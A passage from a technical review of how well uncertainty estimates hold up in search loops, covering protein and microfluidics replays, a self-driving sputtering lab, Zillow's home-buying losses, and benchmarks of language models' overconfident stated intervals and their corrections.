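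The experimental setup may also have favored greedy choice. The searches started with 10% of the training data (hundreds or thousands of proteins), and each round increased the data by roughly 80%. A batch that large is likely to include varied proteins even if the program is not designed to select for variety. The result is therefore weak evidence about a search that has thirty measurements and picks one protein at a time.

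*Active learning-assisted directed evolution* reports that simulated searches on two protein data sets did better than random sampling and directed evolution, the traditional cycle of mutation and selection. This result does not show that uncertainty helped, since a greedy program, which picks the candidates with the highest predicted values and ignores uncertainty, might also have done better than those two methods.

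### Loss of coverage on new devices

The clearest coverage figures come from microfluidics, the handling of tiny amounts of liquid in narrow channels. In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), Zhang, an independent researcher, trained models on a public table of 868 experiments to predict droplet diameter, then built 90% intervals with conformalized quantile regression. On held-out rows of the same table, the intervals covered 91.0% of outcomes and averaged 29 micrometers in width. On 64 rows from other published experiments, they covered only 55.1%. Their average width rose by 28%, to 37 micrometers, but the typical percentage error doubled.

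Experiments from other laboratories were not exchangeable with the rows used for calibration, so the conformal guarantee did not apply to them. Calibrating on whole groups of device shapes instead of random rows raised coverage on these outside experiments to 84.8%, but it also made the intervals 2.6 times as wide, increasing their width to 90 micrometers.

Zhang then replayed searches on six tables, treating each new device, chemical or laboratory as a separate problem. In the hardest version, each search had up to 20 measurements to find a setting whose result was within 3% of a requested value. Across 301 difficult targets, a program that started searching immediately and updated its model after every measurement needed 5.7 measurements on average, while random choice needed 11.4. A rule that also used the intervals did no better than the program.

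That rule is a weak test of uncertainty, however. It treats every candidate whose interval contains the requested value as equally good, then picks the one with the closest prediction. Its choice can differ from that of a program that ignores intervals only when the interval of the candidate with the closest prediction misses the requested value.

The study also included a control that repeated the searches with the results shuffled among the candidates. If a rule still looks better than its rivals on shuffled results, its advantage cannot come from what it learned. None of the rules for choosing the first measurements without outcome data, including one that started with the widest intervals, showed a gain that remained after accounting for this control.

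### What replay cannot test

*Predicting high-fitness viral protein variants with Bayesian active learning and biophysics* explains that researchers rely on replaying searches with existing measurements because the quality of untested variants is unknown in a live search. But a replay can choose only candidates that somebody has measured. Chemists tend to measure molecules that they can make and expect to be interesting, so the data may leave out options that looked unpromising. A replay cannot show whether a search would have missed those options, or how well the intervals would have covered them.

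Replays also make it harder for a program to get stuck. A program that keeps choosing one family of molecules eventually uses it up and has to move on, whereas a search over continuous settings can always find another point between two tested ones. In the solubility replay, random choice found 23% of the hits, which suggests the searches measured nearly a quarter of all the molecules. With that many measurements, even a badly overconfident program would probably leave its first region.

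Finally, most tables contain one fixed result per candidate, so repeating a test returns the same number. Instruments don't drift unless the researcher simulates it, and no experiment fails halfway.

### Live campaigns in automated laboratories

All these difficulties arise in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines carry out most of the work. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimization to grow thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The program set the temperature, the power and two gas flows to minimize the Urbach energy, a measure of disorder in the film. It chose 59 runs after seven starting ones. The best film, from run 56, had an Urbach energy of 182 millielectronvolts, and a repeat at the same settings gave 184.

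Wakabayashi and colleagues designed the program to avoid getting stuck near a local optimum. At every step it draws a new prior mean at random between the lowest and highest results so far. A low draw makes untested regions look promising, and a high draw favors settings near known good ones. This can encourage exploration, but it does not correct overconfidence, because the prior mean does not affect the interval widths for given hyperparameters. The researchers cite earlier benchmark simulations as evidence that the random draws work. The campaign had no comparison run without them, and the main text describes no stall and reports no interval coverage.

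The loop missed a better setting. A human experimenter later used rules drawn from the loop's data, tuning one setting at a time and then temperature and oxygen together. This search reached 163 meV after 85 runs, at 562 °C and 97 watts instead of the loop's 507 °C and 119 watts. This does not show that the loop's intervals were too narrow, because the experimenter needed 65 runs to match the loop's best film, even with the loop's data as a guide, and the further improvement took more runs than the loop had.

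Direct laboratory comparisons of selection rules are more informative. *Active learning-guided mechanistic modeling reveals context-specific regulators of CXCL9 expression* looked for conditions that make pancreatic cancer cells produce more CXCL9, a protein that attracts immune cells. In simulations, greedy choice found high-response conditions faster, while choosing the most uncertain conditions produced a model that predicted better overall. The paper reports that experiments on real cells confirmed these differences. Because choosing only by uncertainty does not aim for high responses, the comparison does not show whether a rule that balances predicted response and uncertainty, using well-calibrated intervals, would beat greedy choice.

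A live search can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to its intervals. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on a language model set up and supervised Bayesian optimization. In one campaign, a robotic platform mixed liquids to achieve a contact angle (the angle at which a drop meets a surface) of about 65°. The agent identified and corrected a measurement failure partway through, and the angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8°. It then concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target and recommended changing the formulation.

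Calibration matters for the agent's conclusion that the target was unattainable, because that conclusion involves a prediction about untested mixtures. If the intervals are too narrow, a program could reach such a conclusion too early. Better calibration would not have repaired the faulty measurements, however.

Möller and colleagues also describe an earlier catalysis campaign in which a language model proposed the experiments. In a search over 25 variables, the model concentrated on a narrow set of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. A team of experts, also limited to 160 experiments, tried more varied formulations and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. The model seems to have converged prematurely, which came to light because the experts searched the same space. But it did not use a surrogate's prediction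 intervals to choose experiments, so the case does not show what better calibration would have changed.

In another study they cite, researchers randomly shuffled the measured outcomes, and the performance of language-model agents hardly changed. The agents were apparently relying on what they had learned in training rather than on the new results, and more accurate intervals cannot help a system that does not use its data.

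### Zillow's home-buying business

In 2018, the American property website Zillow launched Zillow Offers, a service that forecast what homes would sell for, bought them, renovated them where necessary and resold them. Zillow Group (2021) announced on November 2, 2021 that it would close the service. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated."

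In the same announcement, the company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

Barton came close to saying that the company had underestimated its uncertainty. But the announcement contains no prediction intervals or record of forecast errors, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company's intervals were too narrow, its forecasts were too high on average, or both.

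Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow told investors it had bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought, or 8% of the average price of the homes sold. Independent errors could not plausibly cause a loss this large. If each forecast missed by about 10% in a random direction, the average error over 9,680 homes would be about 0.1%. The company must have either made an error that affected many homes at once, such as misjudging the whole market, or bought mostly homes it had overvalued.

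Sellers could have caused the second problem. Suppose Zillow's offers are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10%, and every owner knows their home's value and accepts only higher offers. The accepted offers would be about 8% too high on average. This is similar to the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers do the choosing. The match with the actual write-down is a coincidence, because the 10% is an assumption and real owners know less and value a quick sale. Zillow did not mention this effect in its announcement. Sellers had been free to refuse low offers since 2018, so selection alone does not explain why such a large write-down came in that quarter.

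Other problems added to the losses or influenced the decision to close. Zillow said a shortage of renovation and resale capacity had delayed sales, and longer delays make forecasts less reliable. The home-buying segment had already lost $76 million in the same quarter of 2020. Barton also said expanding the service would make earnings and the balance sheet too volatile. That concern makes sense if many homes share the same forecast error, because buying more of them does not average it out.

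ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported that Zillow closed the business because it found prices too hard to forecast six months or more ahead and because the business would need too much capital. *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can’t Forecast Future Home Prices*, a blog post on The Truth About Mortgage, gives only forecasting as the cause in its title, but notes that Zillow's shareholder letter also cited COVID-19 and an imbalance between supply and demand. Either the pandemic or the imbalance could have caused an error shared across the forecasts.

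Zillow acted on forecasts that were too high, which is a different mistake from premature convergence. It discovered the error because it bought the homes and eventually learned what they would sell for. If its forecasts had been too low, owners would have refused its offers, and the missed profits would not have appeared in its accounts.

### Options that nobody tried

Most deployed loops record results only for the options they chose, and the best result so far levels off both when a search has found the optimum and when it is stuck. Distinguishing the two requires testing options that the model rates as poor. Companies have little reason to do this while results look acceptable, and research teams are more likely to publish campaigns that went well.

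Occasional random tests can reveal a large neglected region. If $n$ randomly chosen settings all turn out worse than the loop's best, then with 95% confidence the share of better settings is below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This limit is 14% after 20 tests and 5% after 60, if measurements are exact. Small regions are much harder to rule out. When Wakabayashi and colleagues added 63 runs spread across the gaps in their data, none beat the experimenter's 163 meV. Even if those runs had been random, up to about 5% of the possible settings could still be better. The experimenter found the 163 meV film in a final search that covered only about 3% of the possible combinations of temperature and oxygen flow, with the other two settings already tuned.

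## Tests of the intervals that language models state

Language models now forecast events, tune software and propose experiments, often without a surrogate model. They produce text, not a standard deviation for every option, so whoever builds the loop has to find a way to get uncertainty estimates from them.

### Ways of eliciting uncertainty

The simplest way to get an interval from a language model is to ask for one. The prompt can request an interval with a stated probability, or quantiles such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, which are the ends of an 80% interval. This procedure does not ensure that the intervals contain the true value as often as the stated probability implies.

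Another way to get an interval is to ask the same question many times and use the spread of the answers. If a model estimates a design's injury score 100 times, the range that remains after dropping the five lowest and five highest answers is roughly a 90% interval. When the answer is a whole number, a single query may be enough. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a distribution from the probabilities that a model assigned to each possible first piece of its answer. Enough of these probabilities were available for only one of the three commercial models they tested.

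*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by training a small add-on model to predict quantiles from the language model's internal activations. The resulting 50%, 90% and 95% intervals contained close to those shares of the language model's own sampled answers. This shows that the add-on describes the distribution of the language model's answers accurately, but it doesn't establish whether those answers are correct.

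Engineers can also train a model to predict its own chance of being correct, using questions with known answers. This gives a confidence level for each answer, not an interval.

Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports tests in which models gave their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Average totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the prompt attributed the answer to the user, and from 198% to 315% when it attributed the answer to the model. An agent that evaluates experiments it has just proposed is also judging its own answers.

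### How often stated intervals contain the true value

Epstein and colleagues built the FermiEval benchmark from rough-estimate questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten. On 500 test questions, three small commercial models gave 99% intervals that contained the true answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference to coverage. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained 63% of the true answers, its 95% intervals contained 59%, and its 99% intervals contained 64%.

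*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search an archive of earlier news. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) had twelve models write and run code to estimate causal effects in artificial data sets whose true effects the researchers knew. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave six models the registered plans of economic studies, mostly randomized experiments, and asked them to predict results published after the models' training data ended.

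These tests use different nominal levels, so to make them comparable, the last column of the table shows how many times wider the intervals would have to be to reach nominal coverage if the errors were normal and centered on zero.

| Test | Task | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Rough estimates | 99% | about 65% | 2.8 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9–44% | 3.4–17 |
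| Qin and Andriushchenko | Forecasts using news | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | 1.3–1.9 |
| Leban and colleagues | Effects estimated from data | 95% | 39% | 3.8 |
| Vivalt, GPT-5.1 | Results of economic studies | 80% | 65.3% | 1.4 |
| Vivalt, five newer models | Results of economic studies | 80% | 74.7–82.9% | 0.9–1.1 |

The wording of the questions may explain part of the very low coverage that Hobor and colleagues found. In their example prompt, they ask for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as a survey's sampling error. With 5,000 respondents, that error is at most about 1.4 percentage points either way, however uncertain the model's estimate is.

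### Whether newer models do better

In QuantSightBench, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had higher coverage than their predecessors, but some of the gains were tiny. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes and GPT-5.4's covered 75.3%. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the difference between them. GPT-5.1 had the better interval score.

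Vivalt's results suggest a larger improvement. Of the six models, only GPT-5.1 had coverage that differed significantly from 80%. Both tests included GPT-5.1, and its intervals were about 1.4 times too narrow in each, so the newer models do not seem to have done better simply because the questions were easier. However, Claude Opus 4.6 was also in both tests, and its intervals covered only 73.6% of outcomes in QuantSightBench, slightly less than GPT-5.1's, yet it was among the five well-calibrated models in Vivalt's test. The type of question therefore matters as well as the age of the model. Vivalt's models were given a detailed description of each study and were prompted to allow for sampling error in the published result.

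Vivalt's test also has less power than a test with 1,459 independent questions, because its questions come from only 36 papers and results from the same paper are likely to be related. If each paper counted as one independent case, a well-calibrated model's coverage would have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss mild overconfidence.

The newest model in Vivalt's test, GPT-6 Astra, did much worse in CausalDS, where its 95% intervals covered 46% of true effects. Across all twelve models, coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the most corrupted data, in which several noisy measurements replaced some of the variables. The agents had to reconstruct those variables from a small set of rows that also contained the true values.

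The agents usually chose a reasonable method. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was acceptably close to the true effect but the interval was too narrow, and typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. Nearly all the failed analyses by leading models used a standard formula or a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the data. These intervals omit the error in the reconstructed variables unless the agent uses a bootstrap and repeats the reconstruction for each resample. If the agents omitted this error, they made the same mistake as a Gaussian-process program that treats estimated hyperparameters as exact.

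### Effects of the prompt and the question

In QuantSightBench, prompts that asked for a 90% interval instead of leaving the confidence level open raised coverage from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Opus 4.6. Most models' intervals contained over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

More reasoning has had mixed effects. In QuantSightBench, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but had no consistent effect on GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no overall effect on coverage, although intervals became wider relative to the estimates. Search has also had mixed effects. Searching news improved coverage in QuantSightBench, especially for weaker models. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, web search made already accurate models less accurate and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140%.

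Even when the intervals are too narrow, their relative widths can be informative. Vivalt found that models gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, and so did Qin and Andriushchenko. Using these widths could change what a decision loop does. Vivalt ranked predicted effects by their 90th percentile, much as a confidence-bound rule would when higher values are better. Between 21% and 40% of the top tenth differed from a ranking by predicted mean. Some of the difference may reflect studies with noisier results rather than a better chance of a large effect.

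### Forecasting tournaments and human intervals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare programs with people, but they are designed to rank forecasters, not to measure coverage. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describe a contest in early 2026 in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The best bots, combined into a team, scored slightly below the professionals overall and slightly above them on 21 numeric questions. The score depends on the probability that a forecast gives to the actual outcome, so it penalizes overconfidence but doesn't separate it from inaccuracy. Metaculus reported average scores for numeric questions, but not how often outcomes fell inside the bots' intervals. Its software also rejected numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's set range, so some of the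 worst forecasts were never scored.

People's intervals are also too narrow. In experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa began in the late 1960s, business students gave 98% intervals for general-knowledge quantities, and roughly 40% of the true values fell outside them. By the measure in the table, those intervals were nearly three times too narrow, about the same as those of the small models in FermiEval, though the comparison is rough because the questions were different. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) directly compares people and models on 2,000 questions, but it covers confidence in single answers, not intervals.

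### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when its training rewards accurate self-assessment. They used ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option, and trained an adapted copy of the model to predict that probability before answering. The test questions came from categories that were not in the training data.

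The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Some of this gain may come from a change in method, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as text, whereas the researchers read the trained models' confidence from internal activations.

Yax and colleagues then compared confidence with the consistency of a model's answers, which they defined as

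$$1-\frac{H}{\log M},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $M$ the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always gives the same answer.

On medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99, respectively. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the test questions differed from the training data. The arithmetic categories were very similar to one another, while the medical test questions covered separate specialties. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but followed consistency on medicine and science. The less an individual question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed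 consistency.

These were fairly small models answering without written reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.

### Why a consistent error stays invisible

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, because the formula does not use the correct answer. The model's accuracy is 97% if the favored option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but confidence based on consistency is the same in both cases. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish the two cases, since about 97 of every 100 repetitions give the same answer. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although on many questions the model almost always chose the same wrong option.

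Training can expose such an error if the training data includes similar questions that the model got wrong. In a decision loop, those examples exist only for options that somebody has tried.

In one CausalDS case, eight leading models ran three times each, and all 24 results agreed closely but missed the true effect. The true effect was −0.121, but noisy measurements made it look close to zero. One model estimated −0.017, with an interval from about −0.048 to 0.013.

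A model's repeated answers may differ little even when their error is large. When Vivalt ran GPT-6 Astra's forecasts a second time, the predicted effects changed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations of the outcome. The average error was 0.098, about nine times as large, although part of that was sampling error in the published results. On these questions, an interval based on the spread of repeated forecasts would have been far too narrow, but the intervals that the model stated when asked had about the right coverage.

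### Corrections for stated intervals

Conformal prediction brought coverage close to the nominal level in both studies that tried it. Epstein and colleagues also found that it reduced the average interval score for GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals from 238 to 109 (lower is better). Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the answers in each group for calibration, up to 30 cases per group, and brought most groups close to 95% coverage. In both studies, the calibration questions were of the same kind as the test questions, which a decision loop cannot ensure.

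Reading probabilities directly from the model requires no calibration set. This raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% at nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The interval score improved at the 95% and 99% levels but got worse at the 90% level.

Epstein and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why coverage barely rises with the nominal level. They suppose that in each reply, the model considers only a random slice of its full distribution, containing a share $\beta$ of the probability, and treats it as the whole. An interval with nominal level $1-\alpha$ then contains only

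$$(1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

of the full distribution. If $\beta$ is 0.65, coverage is 59% at a nominal level of 90% and 64% at 99%, which is close to what they observed.

This explanation suggests a remedy. For a 90% interval, the program asks the model for the interval many times, then takes the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. A slice starts at a random point between 0 and $1-\beta$ on the probability scale, so the 5th percentile of the lower limits lies at $0.05(1-\beta)+0.05\beta=0.05$, as it should for any $\beta$. In the reported tests, this adjustment reduced overconfidence at high nominal levels. But it can recover only the model's own distribution, and if that is centered on the wrong value, the corrected interval will be too.

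*LEAP* (2026) describes a forecasting method that doesn't use the language model's stated confidence. The model supplies an estimate, and a fixed table sets the standard deviation according to recorded facts about the evidence. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winners of the Metaculus tournaments combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme predictions. These practices were observed among winners rather than tested in controlled experiments, and bot makers in the spring survey disagreed about whether recalibration helps.

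### Language models that run the search

A language model can replace the surrogate, propose candidates for another model to assess, or run the whole search as an agent. Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, tested the first two roles by repeating experiments with LLAMBO, a system that uses text prompts to predict how settings will perform and to suggest new ones. They replaced the original GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 70B.

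When used as a surrogate trained on a single task, the language model predicted less accurately than a Gaussian process. Removing the descriptive text from the prompts made its accuracy and calibration markedly worse. Its uncertainty estimates therefore depended partly on what it already associated with the words, not only on the results of the search. These associations help when a task resembles familiar ones, but on an unusual task they could produce consistent errors that asking the model the same question repeatedly would not reveal. Smaller language models gave unstable or invalid predictions.

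The model's proposals were better and more diverse than those of random sampling or an established statistical method, so it did not explore too little. The catalysis campaign described in the previous section did show evidence of premature convergence, but that evidence comes from what the model tried, not from any measurement of its confidence.

Behavior alone cannot show that narrow intervals caused such a failure. No formula determines a language model's choices from its intervals, so it can state a wide interval for an untested option and still propose another variation on a familiar one. It may also barely use the new results, as in the experiments where shuffling the outcomes hardly changed the agents' performance. To separate these causes, researchers would have to record intervals for both the options the model chose and those it did not, then test whether changing the intervals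 changed its choices.

CausalDS gives some evidence about repeated attempts, although its agents analyzed fixed data and did not choose new experiments. When an agent got a numerical task materially wrong in one run, it did so in all three runs 52% of the time, so starting again often did not help. The leading models' failed numerical analyses took an average of 14.5 commands, compared with 7.8 for successful tasks, so these models did not fail by stopping early.

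Many designs leave the uncertainty to a statistical model. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that in recent methods, a standard acquisition rule still determines the final choice at each step. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) gives the agent control of the search but uses a Bayesian program for the predictions and acquisition calculations. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) instead turns the language model into a surrogate by training it on the search results and calculating an approximate distribution for the weights of its last layer. Protein tests by Greenman and colleagues on smaller networks showed that this kind of last layer does not guarantee calibration.
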